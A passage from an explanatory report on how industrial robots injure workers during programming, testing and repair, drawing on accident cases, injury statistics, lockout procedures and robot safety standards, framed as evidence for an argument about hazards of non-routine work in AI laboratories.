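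These multiples combine data from different countries and decades, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. Jones's logs also leave out programming and repairs done outside production hours. But even if non-routine work took up half of all the time, which seems far too much for a production machine, the Finnish injury rate would still be four times higher outside undisturbed runs than during them, and the South Korean rate for non-routine work would be about 1.2 times the rate for operation. The data therefore support the first premise of the argument from robots to AI laboratories, that serious harm clusters in non-routine work, better as a claim about the rate per hour than about the share of injuries.

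Much of the difference in injury rates per hour may come from the fence, since nobody should be near the arm during production in a well-fenced cell. Without that exposure to compare, the high rate does not show that a person standing near the arm is in more danger while repairing it than during production.

### What a fence does to the figures

Suppose a factory has 100 robot injuries a year, 60 in production and 40 in non-routine work. It then builds fences with interlocked gates, which prevent 90% of the production injuries but none of the injuries in non-routine work.

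| | Before fencing | After fencing |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in production | 60 | 6 |
| Injuries in non-routine work | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |
| Non-routine share | 40% | 87% |

The non-routine share more than doubles, although repairers and programmers are as safe as before. If the hours also stay the same, the injury rate in non-routine work does not change, but its ratio to the production rate grows tenfold. A rising share could therefore mean that one phase has become safer, that another has become more dangerous, or both. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of injuries and the exposure in each phase.

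American robot deaths show a similar pattern, but fencing alone cannot explain it. Between the first and second halves of the period Layne studied, deaths whose descriptions did not mention maintenance fell from 11 to six, as we would expect if fencing had improved. But deaths whose descriptions did mention it doubled, and better fencing alone should have left that number unchanged. Part of the reason may be that later descriptions were fuller, and there are no exposure figures to test other explanations.

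A fence can also increase the amount of non-routine work. At one of Jones's factories, the design of the cell made it hard to inspect the robots from outside, so workers stopped production and went behind the barrier to check the system and the parts. The other systems hardly ever needed such stops.

### Where hazards begin

Injury records show the phase in which somebody was hurt, which may come years after the mistake that caused the injury. If an engineer specifies the wrong interlock and a repairer dies because of it ten years later, the death can be classified under maintenance, when the harm occurred, or under specification, when the hazard was introduced. Both classifications are correct, but they suggest different remedies.

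The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has sorted failures by their origin. For HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide to failures in industrial control systems, it classified 34 incidents by the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a news report for facilities managers, gives the results as percentages. The counts here are worked out from them:

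| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |

FMLink reports that about three fifths of the failures were built in before operation began, but the first three rows add up to 65%, closer to two thirds. Specification and design alone account for 59%. Only 15% of the failures originated in operation and maintenance. Another fifth came from changes to systems already in service, so hazards typical of early phases of work can also arise in an old machine.

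These figures are not specific to robots, and HSE chose the incidents as lessons, so they may not be typical of control failures in general. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings remain valid. Choosing a single primary cause also involves judgement. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a plan for a successor to the HSE analysis, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) note that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both have a valid view.

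Still, individual robot cases show that a hazard can be created at one stage and cause harm at another. The company whose die-cast operator died in 1984 had installed a steel "safety pole" to restrain the robot's arm if it moved erratically. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the robot pinned the operator against that pole. Installing the pole had created the crushing point, but the harm occurred later, during automatic operation.

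A test can break this chain. At another of Jones's factories, engineers fitted an abort button that sent the robot at high speed to a set point away from its work. When they tested the button, they realised that the arm could hit anyone inside the fence, so they replaced it with one that interrupted the program. The test itself carried some risk, and an injury during it would have increased the share of injuries that occurred in testing. A factory that skipped such tests would have no testing injuries, but it would leave the hazard for an operator or repairer to discover.

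## Why people are hurt while programming, testing and repairing robots

Accident investigations explain why non-routine work is dangerous better than injury rates can, because they often establish what the person was doing, what set the machine moving and why nothing stopped it. The second premise of the argument from robots to AI laboratories is that identifiable conditions of non-routine work cause harm to cluster in that work, and the evidence for it comes mostly from such cases.

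### The die-casting death of July 1984

About a month after the die-cast operator's accident, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sent an epidemiologist and two engineers to the factory. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* gives their findings, and Sanderson and colleagues at the institute published a longer account. They call the operator's death the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. However, the arm of an automated transfer vehicle had crushed Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a history on the technology website Hackaday.

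The die-cast operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience. Many at the company considered him one of the most skilled at working with its two robots, and he had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course less than three weeks before. The course taught operators not to enter a robot's working area while the robot was running. Fellow workers had seen him enter it anyway and had warned him.

His robot, a hydraulic Unimate, took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press that trimmed off the excess metal. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails and an interlocked gate guarded the cell but left gaps of 32 inches (81 cm) between the gate and the die-casting machine and 19 inches (48 cm) beside the trim press. Anyone could walk in without opening the gate, and the robot would keep running.

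At about 1 p.m. on Saturday 21 July, the operator entered the robot's work area, either through a gap or over the rail. He was carrying an air hose, so several co-workers believed he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The rear of the robot swung round and pinned him against the steel "safety pole". Neither he nor the managers had realised that the back of the robot could trap someone there. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pressing, because its controller was still driving it along the programmed path.

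The worker at the next machine could not see into the cell, and he heard the hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers tried to move the robot with its teach pendant and failed. The director of manufacturing freed the operator using a second pendant, fetched from another robot, but the operator died in hospital five days later. The coroner found no visible signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no injury to bones or organs. The long pressure on his chest therefore probably did more harm than the first impact.

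Several changes might have saved him. A complete fence might have kept him out, and without the pole the robot would have had nothing to pin him against there. A robot that reversed on meeting an obstruction would have released him. A clear view from the next machine, or a pendant that his colleagues could use, would have shortened the time he was trapped.

### Missing protection and people within reach

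Some protection has to be off during non-routine work. Kawaguchi and colleagues pointed out that a programmer who teaches a robot from the pendant cannot cut its drive power, because the arm has to move. The power must also stay on during a test run at full speed. A fence does not protect people whose work takes them inside it.

People also bypass safeguards that work. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went to repair a robot behind a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. According to a second-hand account in Hackaday, he climbed over the fence instead and accidentally started the robot in manual mode, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to stop the robot, although opening the fence would have stopped it. Sanderson and colleagues describe what seems to be the same death, but say the robot was already operating when the repairman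 climbed over. In both versions, the interlock did not cut the power because nobody had opened the fence.

A contractor died at Volkswagen's factory in Baunatal, Germany, at the end of June 2015, when a robot his team was setting up grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate (Fox Business, *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*). His employer still owned the robot and had not yet handed it over to Volkswagen (IPESearch, *Robot kills worker at Volkswagen, Germany*, 2015). He was standing inside the safety cage, while a second technician outside it was unharmed (Kokalitcheva, 2015). He had no need to bypass the cage, because installing the robot required somebody to be inside it.

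Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that reach is a particular problem with robots because a robot's arm sweeps through open space around its base, whereas most older machines have their dangerous parts inside. A crane also sweeps through open space, but a person controls it, while a robot can start without a command from anyone nearby. They also warn that even a slow arm can trap somebody if it approaches from behind or from the side. In all five deaths that Sanderson and colleagues compared, the robot struck the worker from behind.

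### Programs and equipment that nobody has proved

A robot can hurt a programmer even when it works correctly. OSHA describes a robot that struck a worker during a programming sequence while functioning as its integrator had set it up. OSHA suggests that the worker may not have known the program's movements, may have stood where the view was poor, or may have lacked a pendant with an enabling device. Even a familiar program can contain rare movements or call another program that runs at a different speed.

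Faults also make robots move unexpectedly. Kawaguchi and colleagues relay a list of incidents from a Japanese car factory that had more than ten unexpected robot movements a year. One robot began to move as soon as someone switched it on, although its interlock conditions were not met. Another swung in the wrong direction during a training session. A third robot's arm shot upwards when workers cut the hydraulic power at the end of a job, so even shutting a robot down could be dangerous. The factory traced most of these incidents to faulty valves, position sensors and circuit boards, and to mistakes in judgement and operation.

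In a 1981 survey by the trade magazine *Nikkei Mechanical*, which Kawaguchi and colleagues also cite, 28.7% of the answers put the average time between robot failures below 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of single-shift work. Around three quarters put it below 1,000 hours. These figures describe early robots and are weak evidence about current ones. Faults were not limited to new installations, and one arm at the car factory sprang up during ordinary summer production. But the first start after a robot is installed or its program is edited carries the added risk of hidden mistakes in wiring or programming, often with people standing nearby.

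### A robot that has stopped

A motionless robot may be switched off, or it may be about to move. Sugimoto and Kawaguchi, in a 1983 paper that Helander and Karwan summarise, list five reasons why a robot might stop:

- somebody has pressed the emergency stop;
- somebody has paused it;
- the machine has failed;
- the software is waiting for a condition, such as the arrival of a part;
- the robot has finished its task.

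Helander and Karwan say that even experienced operators find it hard to tell why a robot has stopped and when they can safely approach it. In a 1982 study, Kawaguchi and colleagues add two more kinds of stop, one that ends an uncontrolled movement and one in which the motors merely hold the arm at a fixed point. A robot that is holding its position or waiting for a condition is still in automatic mode, so it can start again without a human command. An emergency stop did not always cut the power either, because some manufacturers had begun to use powered braking instead.

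In one of their cases, a worker noticed a badly machined part on a conveyor and saw that the loading robot had stopped. He climbed onto the conveyor and lifted the part with both hands. This apparently tripped a limit switch, a sensor that reports when something reaches a given position, and the arm came down on his back. OSHA's service worker also set off a restart by cleaning a sensor, and was struck. In both cases, only the problem had been keeping the robot still, so fixing it let the robot move again.

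A similar restart probably killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts factory in Michigan, on 7 July 2015. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the most likely course of events, on which the parties agreed. Retractable walls divided the production line into zones. A robot in zone 150 had reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 and failed to pick up a trailer hitch. Holbrook entered zone 150, which shut down, then climbed over the wall into zone 140 to guide the robot from there. She should have walked round to the door of zone 140 and requested entry, which would have stopped its robots and raised the walls.

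Zone 140 still had power. After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors there seem to have registered an empty fixture, although it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause that error. A robot from zone 130 then came in with the next hitch and crushed her head. The wall she climbed would normally have risen when zone 150 shut down, but the stuck robot, the fault she had come to repair, was lying across it and holding it down.

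### Judging pauses and distances

The only experiments Helander and Karwan found on whether people can judge a robot's movements by eye were Nagamachi's, published between 1983 and 1986. In one, a robot arm moved at 10 to 50 cm per second, and people reported that they could correct the work beside it only at speeds up to 20 cm per second.

In another experiment, the robot dropped a part beneath its arm and then paused for zero to four seconds. Participants estimated how dangerous it would be to reach in and pick up the part during the pause. They judged pauses of three and four seconds completely safe, whatever the speed of the arm. Nagamachi thought they were wrong, because in a real factory even the longer pauses would have been unsafe and the robot should have been off.

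Nagamachi also asked people to stand as close as they safely could to an approaching arm. The median distance they chose was 1.3 cm at 14 cm per second, the slowest speed, and 19.5 cm at 46 cm per second.

Helander and Karwan considered the findings valuable but hard to interpret, because the participants were students in a university laboratory. The setting probably encouraged them to call the long pauses safe, and they might have judged differently in a real workplace. Helander and Karwan suggested observing robot operators unobtrusively at work. Their criticism seems strongest for the experiment with pauses, because a student who expects the arm to stay still for four seconds may be right that there is time to pick up a part, but a factory worker often does not know how long a stop will last.

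The distances are more worrying, even allowing for the setting. At the speeds tested, the arm would have covered them in about 0.09 and 0.42 seconds. In a separate Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, people took 0.53 seconds on average to release a button when a robot unexpectedly moved towards them. If Nagamachi's participants reacted no faster, the arm would have reached most of them before they could stop it. They may have trusted the experimenter to keep them safe, but workers may similarly trust a familiar machine.

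### Restarts by other people

The person who restarts a robot may not know that someone is inside the cell. In another case from Kawaguchi and colleagues, a worker stepped in among a welding robot's equipment to explain it to two colleagues. The operator pressed the start button without checking, and the arm trapped the worker's chest and abdomen against a frame. In a case OSHA describes, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the maintenance worker's hand. Lockout would have prevented this, but OSHA also faults the switch's position and the fact that restoring power made the robot move.

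People sometimes restart a machine even though they know someone has gone inside. Konradi (2024), in *Regressansprüche bei Vernachlässigung von Kontrollpflichten im Gefahrenbereich*, describes a German case about a caged machine, which may not have been a robot. A supervisor knew that a fitter had entered the cage to make a repair. By his own account, he left for two or three minutes, came back to find the door open, called out a warning, saw nobody, locked the door and started the machine. The fitter was still inside and was very severely injured. In February 2024 the regional court in Itzehoe ruled that this was gross negligence even if the supervisor's version was true. He could have seen most of the cage from the door, and a shout was obviously not enough in a noisy hall.

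Workers can also restart a robot while they are within its reach. One man in the Japanese cases had switched off the link between a robot and a gear-finishing machine so he could adjust the machine. When he switched the link back on, the robot, which had been waiting behind him, extended its arm and crushed him.

### Pressure to restart and confidence from experience

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, died after an accident on 18 June 2016 at Ajin USA, a car-parts manufacturer in Alabama. She and three co-workers had entered a robot cell to clear a sensor fault, and none of them had locked out the machinery. A robot restarted and crushed her. The company had written lockout procedures, but for at least two years it had known that supervisors were not enforcing them effectively, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker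 Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers went into cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing. On two other occasions the supervisors themselves went in without lockout.

Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule. In OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), a regional administrator blamed an employer that "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production". That is the regulator's interpretation, but it fits the repeated entries, because locking out a cell for every sensor fault would have taken time.

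The layout of a factory can increase this pressure. Kawaguchi and colleagues observed that workers find it harder to press the emergency stop on a larger production line, because more production stops with it. Workers can also put pressure on themselves. OSHA warns that people in a hurry to restart may skip shutdown steps or fail to notice where their colleagues are.

OSHA's manual lists over-familiarity as the most common problem among human errors in programming and integration. Workers who know a robot well put themselves in dangerous positions while they program, troubleshoot or maintain it. The die-cast operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby" and had entered its working area before without being hurt. NIOSH recommended that training stress this rule: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

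Uneventful visits are poor evidence of safety. Suppose one unprotected entry in 1,000 leads to an injury. A worker who goes in 100 times still has a 90% chance of never getting hurt, and may conclude that the warnings are exaggerated. Sanderson and colleagues point out that all five dead workers they compared had experience and training. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because factories send experienced people to deal with faults. Most of the dead would probably have been experienced even if experience made no difference to the risk.

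### Worker error and faulty design

NIOSH concluded that the die-cast operator's own behaviour may have been the main factor in his death in 1984. Volkswagen also initially blamed human error for the contractor's death, though it did not specify whose. This view has some merit. The die-cast operator ignored his training and several warnings, Urada and Holbrook both climbed barriers when a safe way in was available, and no factory can stop everyone who is determined to get past its guards.

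The people who die in these accidents are usually trying to fix something, and designers can predict that. Holbrook's husband sued Prodomax, the company that had built the production line. His side accepted that she had misused the line, so the dispute was over whether Prodomax could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled that Prodomax had in fact foreseen it. The company's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing between zones. Yet the lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform right in front of it. The judge allowed the product liability claims to continue but did not find the design defective, and accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

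Within hours of Holbrook's death, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening any one door stopped all the zones involved in the accident. Had the line been programmed this way earlier, opening the door to zone 150 would also have stopped the robots in zones 130 and 140, and climbing the wall would probably not have killed her. The die-casting company replaced its rails with a fence that closed the gaps. These changes show that the same human behaviour can have very different consequences depending on how the equipment is designed. They do not prove that the earlier designs were negligent, since stopping more of a line reduces production and the danger is easier to see after an accident.

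Design also affects how often people make mistakes. At the computer-cabinet factory that Helander and Karwan studied, two robots that did similar work had teach pendants with very different layouts, which confused operators. The keys on one pendant gave no tactile feedback, so it was hard to tell whether a press had registered. OSHA notes that a worker may tell a robot to move left and see it move right, because the robot's left is not always the worker's left.

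Even sorting accidents into human and mechanical causes is difficult. Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed about half of their 18 near accidents to faults in the robot and half to people. But their table lists 14 of the 18 as wrong movements by the robot or neighbouring machines, so several of those movements presumably began with a human mistake. They argued that factories should not rely on workers alone for safety, and that robots should detect people and respond safely.

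Human error put many of these people in danger, but design and management did more to make the danger so great. The 1984 operator's decision to go in contributed, as did the open gap, the pole and the robot's continued pressing. Elsea's death is even harder to blame on one worker, because her supervisors tolerated the practice that killed her and followed it themselves.

### Conditions that make the work dangerous

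These cases support the second premise, but they do not measure how much each condition adds to the risk. Investigators study accidents far more often than the many similar visits that end safely. The conditions are clearly not sufficient for an injury, as the harmless entries at Ajin just before Elsea's accident demonstrate. Being within reach was necessary in every case, but it was not sufficient either, since the arm also had to move when the person did not expect it or could not escape. Seven conditions recur:

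1. Protection is off or bypassed. The safeguards of normal operation do not cover the task, or somebody goes round them.
2. Somebody is within reach. The machine can strike or trap a person directly, with no barrier in between.
3. The system is unproven. Nobody has yet seen this combination of program, wiring and equipment run as it will run now.
4. The machine's state is unclear. People cannot tell whether it is off, waiting or faulty, or what would set it going again.
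5. Someone else can restore power. A colleague, or an automatic signal, can restart the machine without regard to the person working on it.
6. There is pressure to resume production. Each safe shutdown costs time or output, so people skip it and supervisors let them.
7. Familiarity breeds confidence. People who have done the task many times without harm take this as evidence that it is safe.

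## How factories protect people inside a robot's reach

Factories use a second set of safeguards for workers who have to go inside the fence. These include gates that stop the robot, a slow mode that the worker controls, locks on the power supply and formal checks before work starts. Most of these safeguards address one or two of the seven conditions that recur in the accident cases.

### Design first, then guards, then instructions

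Safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out, then to guard against what remains, and only as a last resort to rely on telling people how to behave. Current robot standards set out this ranking as a three-step method. According to OSHA, the method places the duties mainly on the manufacturer and the integrator, and only then on the employer, who is responsible for procedures, supervision, training and protective equipment.

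The ranking makes sense because the higher measures depend less on how people behave. Removing a post that could trap someone protects everyone who enters the cell, including people who ignore the rules. A fence doesn't protect someone who climbs over it, and an instruction helps only when people follow it. The die-cast operator who died in 1984 had received plenty of instruction, but the guard had gaps and the "safety pole" had made the design more dangerous.

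NIOSH published *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) five months after the worker was trapped, and recommended changes at all three levels. Its design advice included more clearance around the robot, since a robot often needs more space than the worker it replaces. NIOSH also recommended instruments for diagnosing faults from outside the robot's range, so workers would have fewer reasons to enter. When someone still had to go in, a second worker should stand by to switch the robot off.

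The ranking is hard to apply to non-routine work. A robot that can lift a casting is just as strong during a repair, and the repairer has to go past the guard to do the job. OSHA classes lockout procedures, entry procedures and signs as administrative controls, which belong to the last step of the ranking. People doing some of the most dangerous work therefore rely heavily on protections that engineers trust less than any others.

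| Safeguard | Condition it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocked gate | Somebody is within reach | People climb over or walk round it |
| Manual mode with an enabling device | Production safeguards are off | The arm arrives before the worker reacts |
| Single point of control | Someone else can start the robot | The worker leaves the robot in automatic mode |
| Lockout | The machine's state is unclear, and someone else can restore power | Workers skip it to save time |
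| Acceptance test | The system is unproven | Later changes make the result out of date |
| Permit to work | There is pressure to resume production | Supervisors sign without checking |

No device in the table directly addresses the confidence that comes from familiarity. NIOSH asked supervisors to watch for this confidence in experienced workers, but supervisors at Ajin had picked up the same habits.

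### Gates, manual mode and the enabling device

People can climb a fence without opening its gate, as Kenji Urada did in 1981. NIOSH therefore recommended backing up the gate's interlock with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that stop the robot whenever anyone crosses the barrier.

A worker who needs the robot to move switches it to manual mode. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key. A programmer who takes the key into the cell can therefore stop anyone outside from switching the robot back to automatic. An access code can replace the key, but a colleague may know it.

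Manual mode should also give the robot a single point of control, which OSHA defines as meaning that motion started from one source cannot be overridden from another. With the pendant in control, a colleague at the panel outside cannot start the arm. This would have helped in the Japanese case where an operator pressed the start button without checking that the cell was empty.

The enabling device then lets the robot move only while someone holds the switch in its middle position. Squeezing it further, into the third position, stops the robot. With an ordinary two-position switch, a worker who clenched a fist in fright would keep the robot moving. The device can also control other equipment in the cell, so that releasing it stops the conveyor or clamp as well as the arm. It protects its holder best, because anyone else in the cell has to rely on the holder to notice the danger.

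In some newer cells, stopping the robot wastes less time, which reduces the pressure to work beside it while it moves. During a "monitored standstill", as the standards now call it, the robot stops but its motors keep their power, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume by itself once sensors show that everyone has left, so a person's safety depends on the sensors continuing to detect them.

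### The speed limit

An enabling device can't help if the arm reaches the worker before the worker reacts, so manual mode also limits speed. The Japanese guidelines of the 1980s recommended a limit of 14 cm per second for teaching. The figure came from the experiment Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984, which measured an average reaction time of 0.53 seconds.

Helander and Karwan describe how it worked. The participants were seven male students, three women and one person listed only as "aged". Each pressed a pendant button that should have raised the arm, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. The researchers timed how long they took to release it. To allow for slow reactions, they added two standard deviations to the average, which gave 1.42 seconds. The distance the arm covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the reaction time:

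$$14\ \text{cm/s} \times 1.42\ \text{s} \approx 20\ \text{cm}$$

The same calculation works for the other limits that standards bodies proposed at the time:

| Speed | Source of the limit | Distance in 0.53 s | Distance in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | Japanese recommendation | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 15 cm/s | Draft by Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company | 8 cm | 22 cm |
| 25 cm/s | US industry standard and international proposal | 13 cm | 36 cm |
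| 50 cm/s | Japanese upper limit if the operator changes the speed | 27 cm | 71 cm |

The Japanese researchers suggested that a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot. (Helander and Karwan give the distance in millimetres, evidently by mistake, because at 14 cm per second the arm would cover 30 mm in about a fifth of a second.) At 14 cm per second, even someone slow to react would release the button just before the arm arrived. At 25 cm per second, the arm would hit that person from 20 or 30 cm away.

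Even the lower limit has less margin than it seems. A few very slow reactions probably skewed the measured times, and 11 people are too few to show how common such reactions are. If reaction times followed a normal distribution, about 98% of them would be under 1.42 seconds, but a normal distribution with this average and spread would also put more than a tenth of the reactions before the arm had moved, which is impossible for a true reaction. The calculation also leaves out the distance the arm needs to stop after the worker releases the button.

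The usual limit became 25 cm per second, without a comparable derivation. Helander and Karwan called it "clearly arbitrary" and said members of the American committees responsible for robot standards recognised this. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, and workers are free to go slower. At the welding factory they visited, operators taught the robots at 0.7 cm per second, so the arm would move only 1 cm in 1.42 seconds. But the fastest speed there, for travel between welds, was 23 to 38 cm per second, which a limit of 25 would have cut by about a third at most.

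Slowing the arm also addresses only one of two ways to fail. Helander and Karwan proposed a model in which the risk of being hit is the sum of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(\text{response too late}) + P(\text{movement wrongly judged safe})$$

For the second term, Helander and Karwan used signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an ambiguous signal is real. If a share $p$ of movements is dangerous, the evidence an ideal observer should demand before pressing stop is proportional to $(1-p)/p$. If dangerous movements fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, this threshold rises about tenfold. A worker beside a reliable robot therefore has good reason to hesitate, since most alarming movements are harmless and each stop takes time. Helander and Karwan offered the model as a basis for future experiments and noted that real observers adjust their threshold less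 than an ideal observer would.

### Lockout, step by step

If a job does not need power, the worker can cut the power off completely. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US regulation, prescribes six steps in a fixed order:

1. Prepare. The worker finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much there is and how to control it.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way, so that the stop itself creates no new hazard.
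3. Isolate it from every energy source with a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker or a valve. Push buttons and selector switches do not count, because they act only on the control circuit.
4. Lock each of these devices in the off position. The lock has to identify the worker who put it there.
5. Release or restrain stored energy, for example in springs, hydraulic lines or a raised arm.
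6. Verify that the machine is dead before starting work.

In the last step, the worker tries to start the machine. OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a model text for employers, gives instructions for this test, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. The worker first checks that nobody is exposed, then presses the start button or operates another normal control. If nothing happens, the worker returns the control to "off" so that the machine isn't switched on when power comes back.

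Trying to start the machine is useful because a stopped robot looks the same whether it has no power or is waiting for a part. The test also catches mistakes such as locking the wrong breaker. But it cannot replace the earlier steps, because a robot waiting for a sensor signal might also not respond to the start button.

The regulation also requires each worker to remove their own lock, so in practice workers keep the keys to their locks. When a team works on one machine, every member puts a personal lock on a shared box or similar device, and the power stays off until the last person has finished. Under an OSHA interpretation, each authorised worker in the group must also have the opportunity to verify the isolation. In the German case where a supervisor called into a cage, heard no answer and started the machine, the fitter's own lock on the power supply would have prevented the restart.

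An employer may remove an absent worker's lock only after confirming that the worker is off site and making every reasonable effort to contact them. The worker must know about the removal before resuming work. A tag without a lock gives even less protection. OSHA requires training on its limits because a tag is only a warning and may "evoke a false sense of security".

Lockout takes time, especially when a repair needs tests under power. For each test, the workers must clear away their tools, get everyone out of the area, remove the locks and switch on the machine. If the repair is not finished, they isolate and lock the machine again. A repair with three unsuccessful test runs needs four lockouts. Robots cannot be taught this way, so manual mode is necessary.

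### Acceptance tests and permits to work

In a site acceptance test, the integrator tests the finished but unproven cell at the factory. OSHA warns against simply trusting the integrator or relying on a quick look. Even identical robots need separate risk assessments, because one may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway.

Test results also go out of date. OSHA advises employers to repeat performance tests, including checks of how well the robot stops and whether the safety distances are still adequate. Employers can also compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings. If the code differs from the one recorded at the last inspection, the settings have changed. This is an easy way to discover an undocumented change, though it does not show whether the new setting is dangerous.

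A permit to work is a written authorisation for a particular job. It typically names the machine, the workers, the time and the precautions, and a responsible person signs it before work begins. OSHA includes permit systems among the employer's organisational measures. Their main advantage is that a person in a hurry does not decide alone whether it is safe to go in. A permit would probably have helped little at Ajin, because the people likely to sign it were themselves entering cells without lockout.

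### The standards of 2025

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete cell. The trade association A3 (2025) published the American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, that September.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists "mode requirements" among its main changes. The maximum for reduced speed is still 25 cm per second, but IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committees, shows reduced speed as a mandatory safety function with a specified level of reliability. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), written by safety staff at the control-equipment supplier KEBA while the standard was still a draft, says that the speed of all but the weakest class of robots must be "safely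 monitored" in manual mode. A safety function therefore has to check that the arm is moving slowly. The American standard of 1986 already required robots to stay below 25 cm per second after any single foreseeable malfunction.

The new edition also adds a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, which IBF Solutions says should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the number of required safety functions has grown from a few to more than 20.

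Maintenance requirements seem to have changed less at the international level. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has clauses on maintenance, on preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space and on unexpected restarts, but none of them appear in its list of main changes. The larger change is in the American standard. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026) reports on a new part for companies that use robot cells, which experts in the United States and Canada developed because ISO standards do not address users. According to ANSI, it covers safe operation, risk assessment and the safety of personnel. The new part fills an important gap because employers are mostly responsible for lockout, permits and supervision, and good cell design does not ensure that anyone uses them.

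### Evidence that the safeguards work

Suresh and colleagues found that robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61%, and less serious claims by 48%. Both declines were statistically significant. They suggest that robot safety standards published from 2006 onwards may have contributed, along with better technology.

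The number of robots was probably rising in the meantime. Suresh and colleagues cite figures showing that annual installations worldwide grew from 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in Ohio had only doubled during the study, a 51% fall in claims would mean about 75% fewer claims per robot. But the study has no count of Ohio's robots or of the hours people worked near them.

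Claims could therefore have fallen without the work becoming safer. Factories may have employed fewer people, or needed fewer of them near each robot. Some large employers may have switched to insuring themselves, which would remove their claims from the data. Injuries of all kinds may also have declined, but the study cannot show this because it does not compare robots with other machinery. The pandemic also disrupted production in 2020, the last year of the data.

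A shift to agency workers explains little of the fall in manufacturing claims. Temporary staffing agencies count as services, even if the injury happens in a factory, so such a shift would make manufacturing look safer. But annual claims in manufacturing fell from 68 to 23, while those in services rose only from 6 to 8.

Deaths did not follow the same pattern. Layne counted 19 robot-related deaths in the whole United States from 1992 to 2004 and 22 from 2005 to 2017. With numbers this small, the underlying rate could have fallen by more than a third, or doubled, and chance could have hidden the change. Deaths per robot have probably fallen, because there are more robots, but here too there is no measure of how often people went near them.

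One possible explanation for the difference is that fences and sensors prevented many minor injuries in production, while people continued to die when they went inside to fix something. The Ohio data cannot be used to test this, because they do not separate production from non-routine work. Better fencing alone could have produced the decline, so these figures are weak evidence for lockout, enabling devices or speed limits. The main argument for lockout is instead that a robot cannot start while its power supply is locked off, and several of the workers in the accident cases died because a robot restarted.

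## Tests, start-ups and repairs that harmed people outside the site

A robot accident usually hurts the worker beside the machine, not people outside the site. Fears about AI mostly concern harm to people outside the laboratory, and robot injuries don't show whether a mistake during testing or repair could harm them. Evidence on that has to come from other technologies. Investigators have linked disasters at an anthrax plant, a nuclear power station and an oil refinery to non-routine work, and all three did some damage beyond the site.

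### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat.

They worked this out from where people had been and how the wind had blown. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients they documented, and 60 of those 66 had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 km south from the compound. Five patients from elsewhere had attended army reserve classes there that began on Monday 2 April. Between that morning and the first recorded illnesses, 2 April was the only day the wind blew along the strip. Livestock also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

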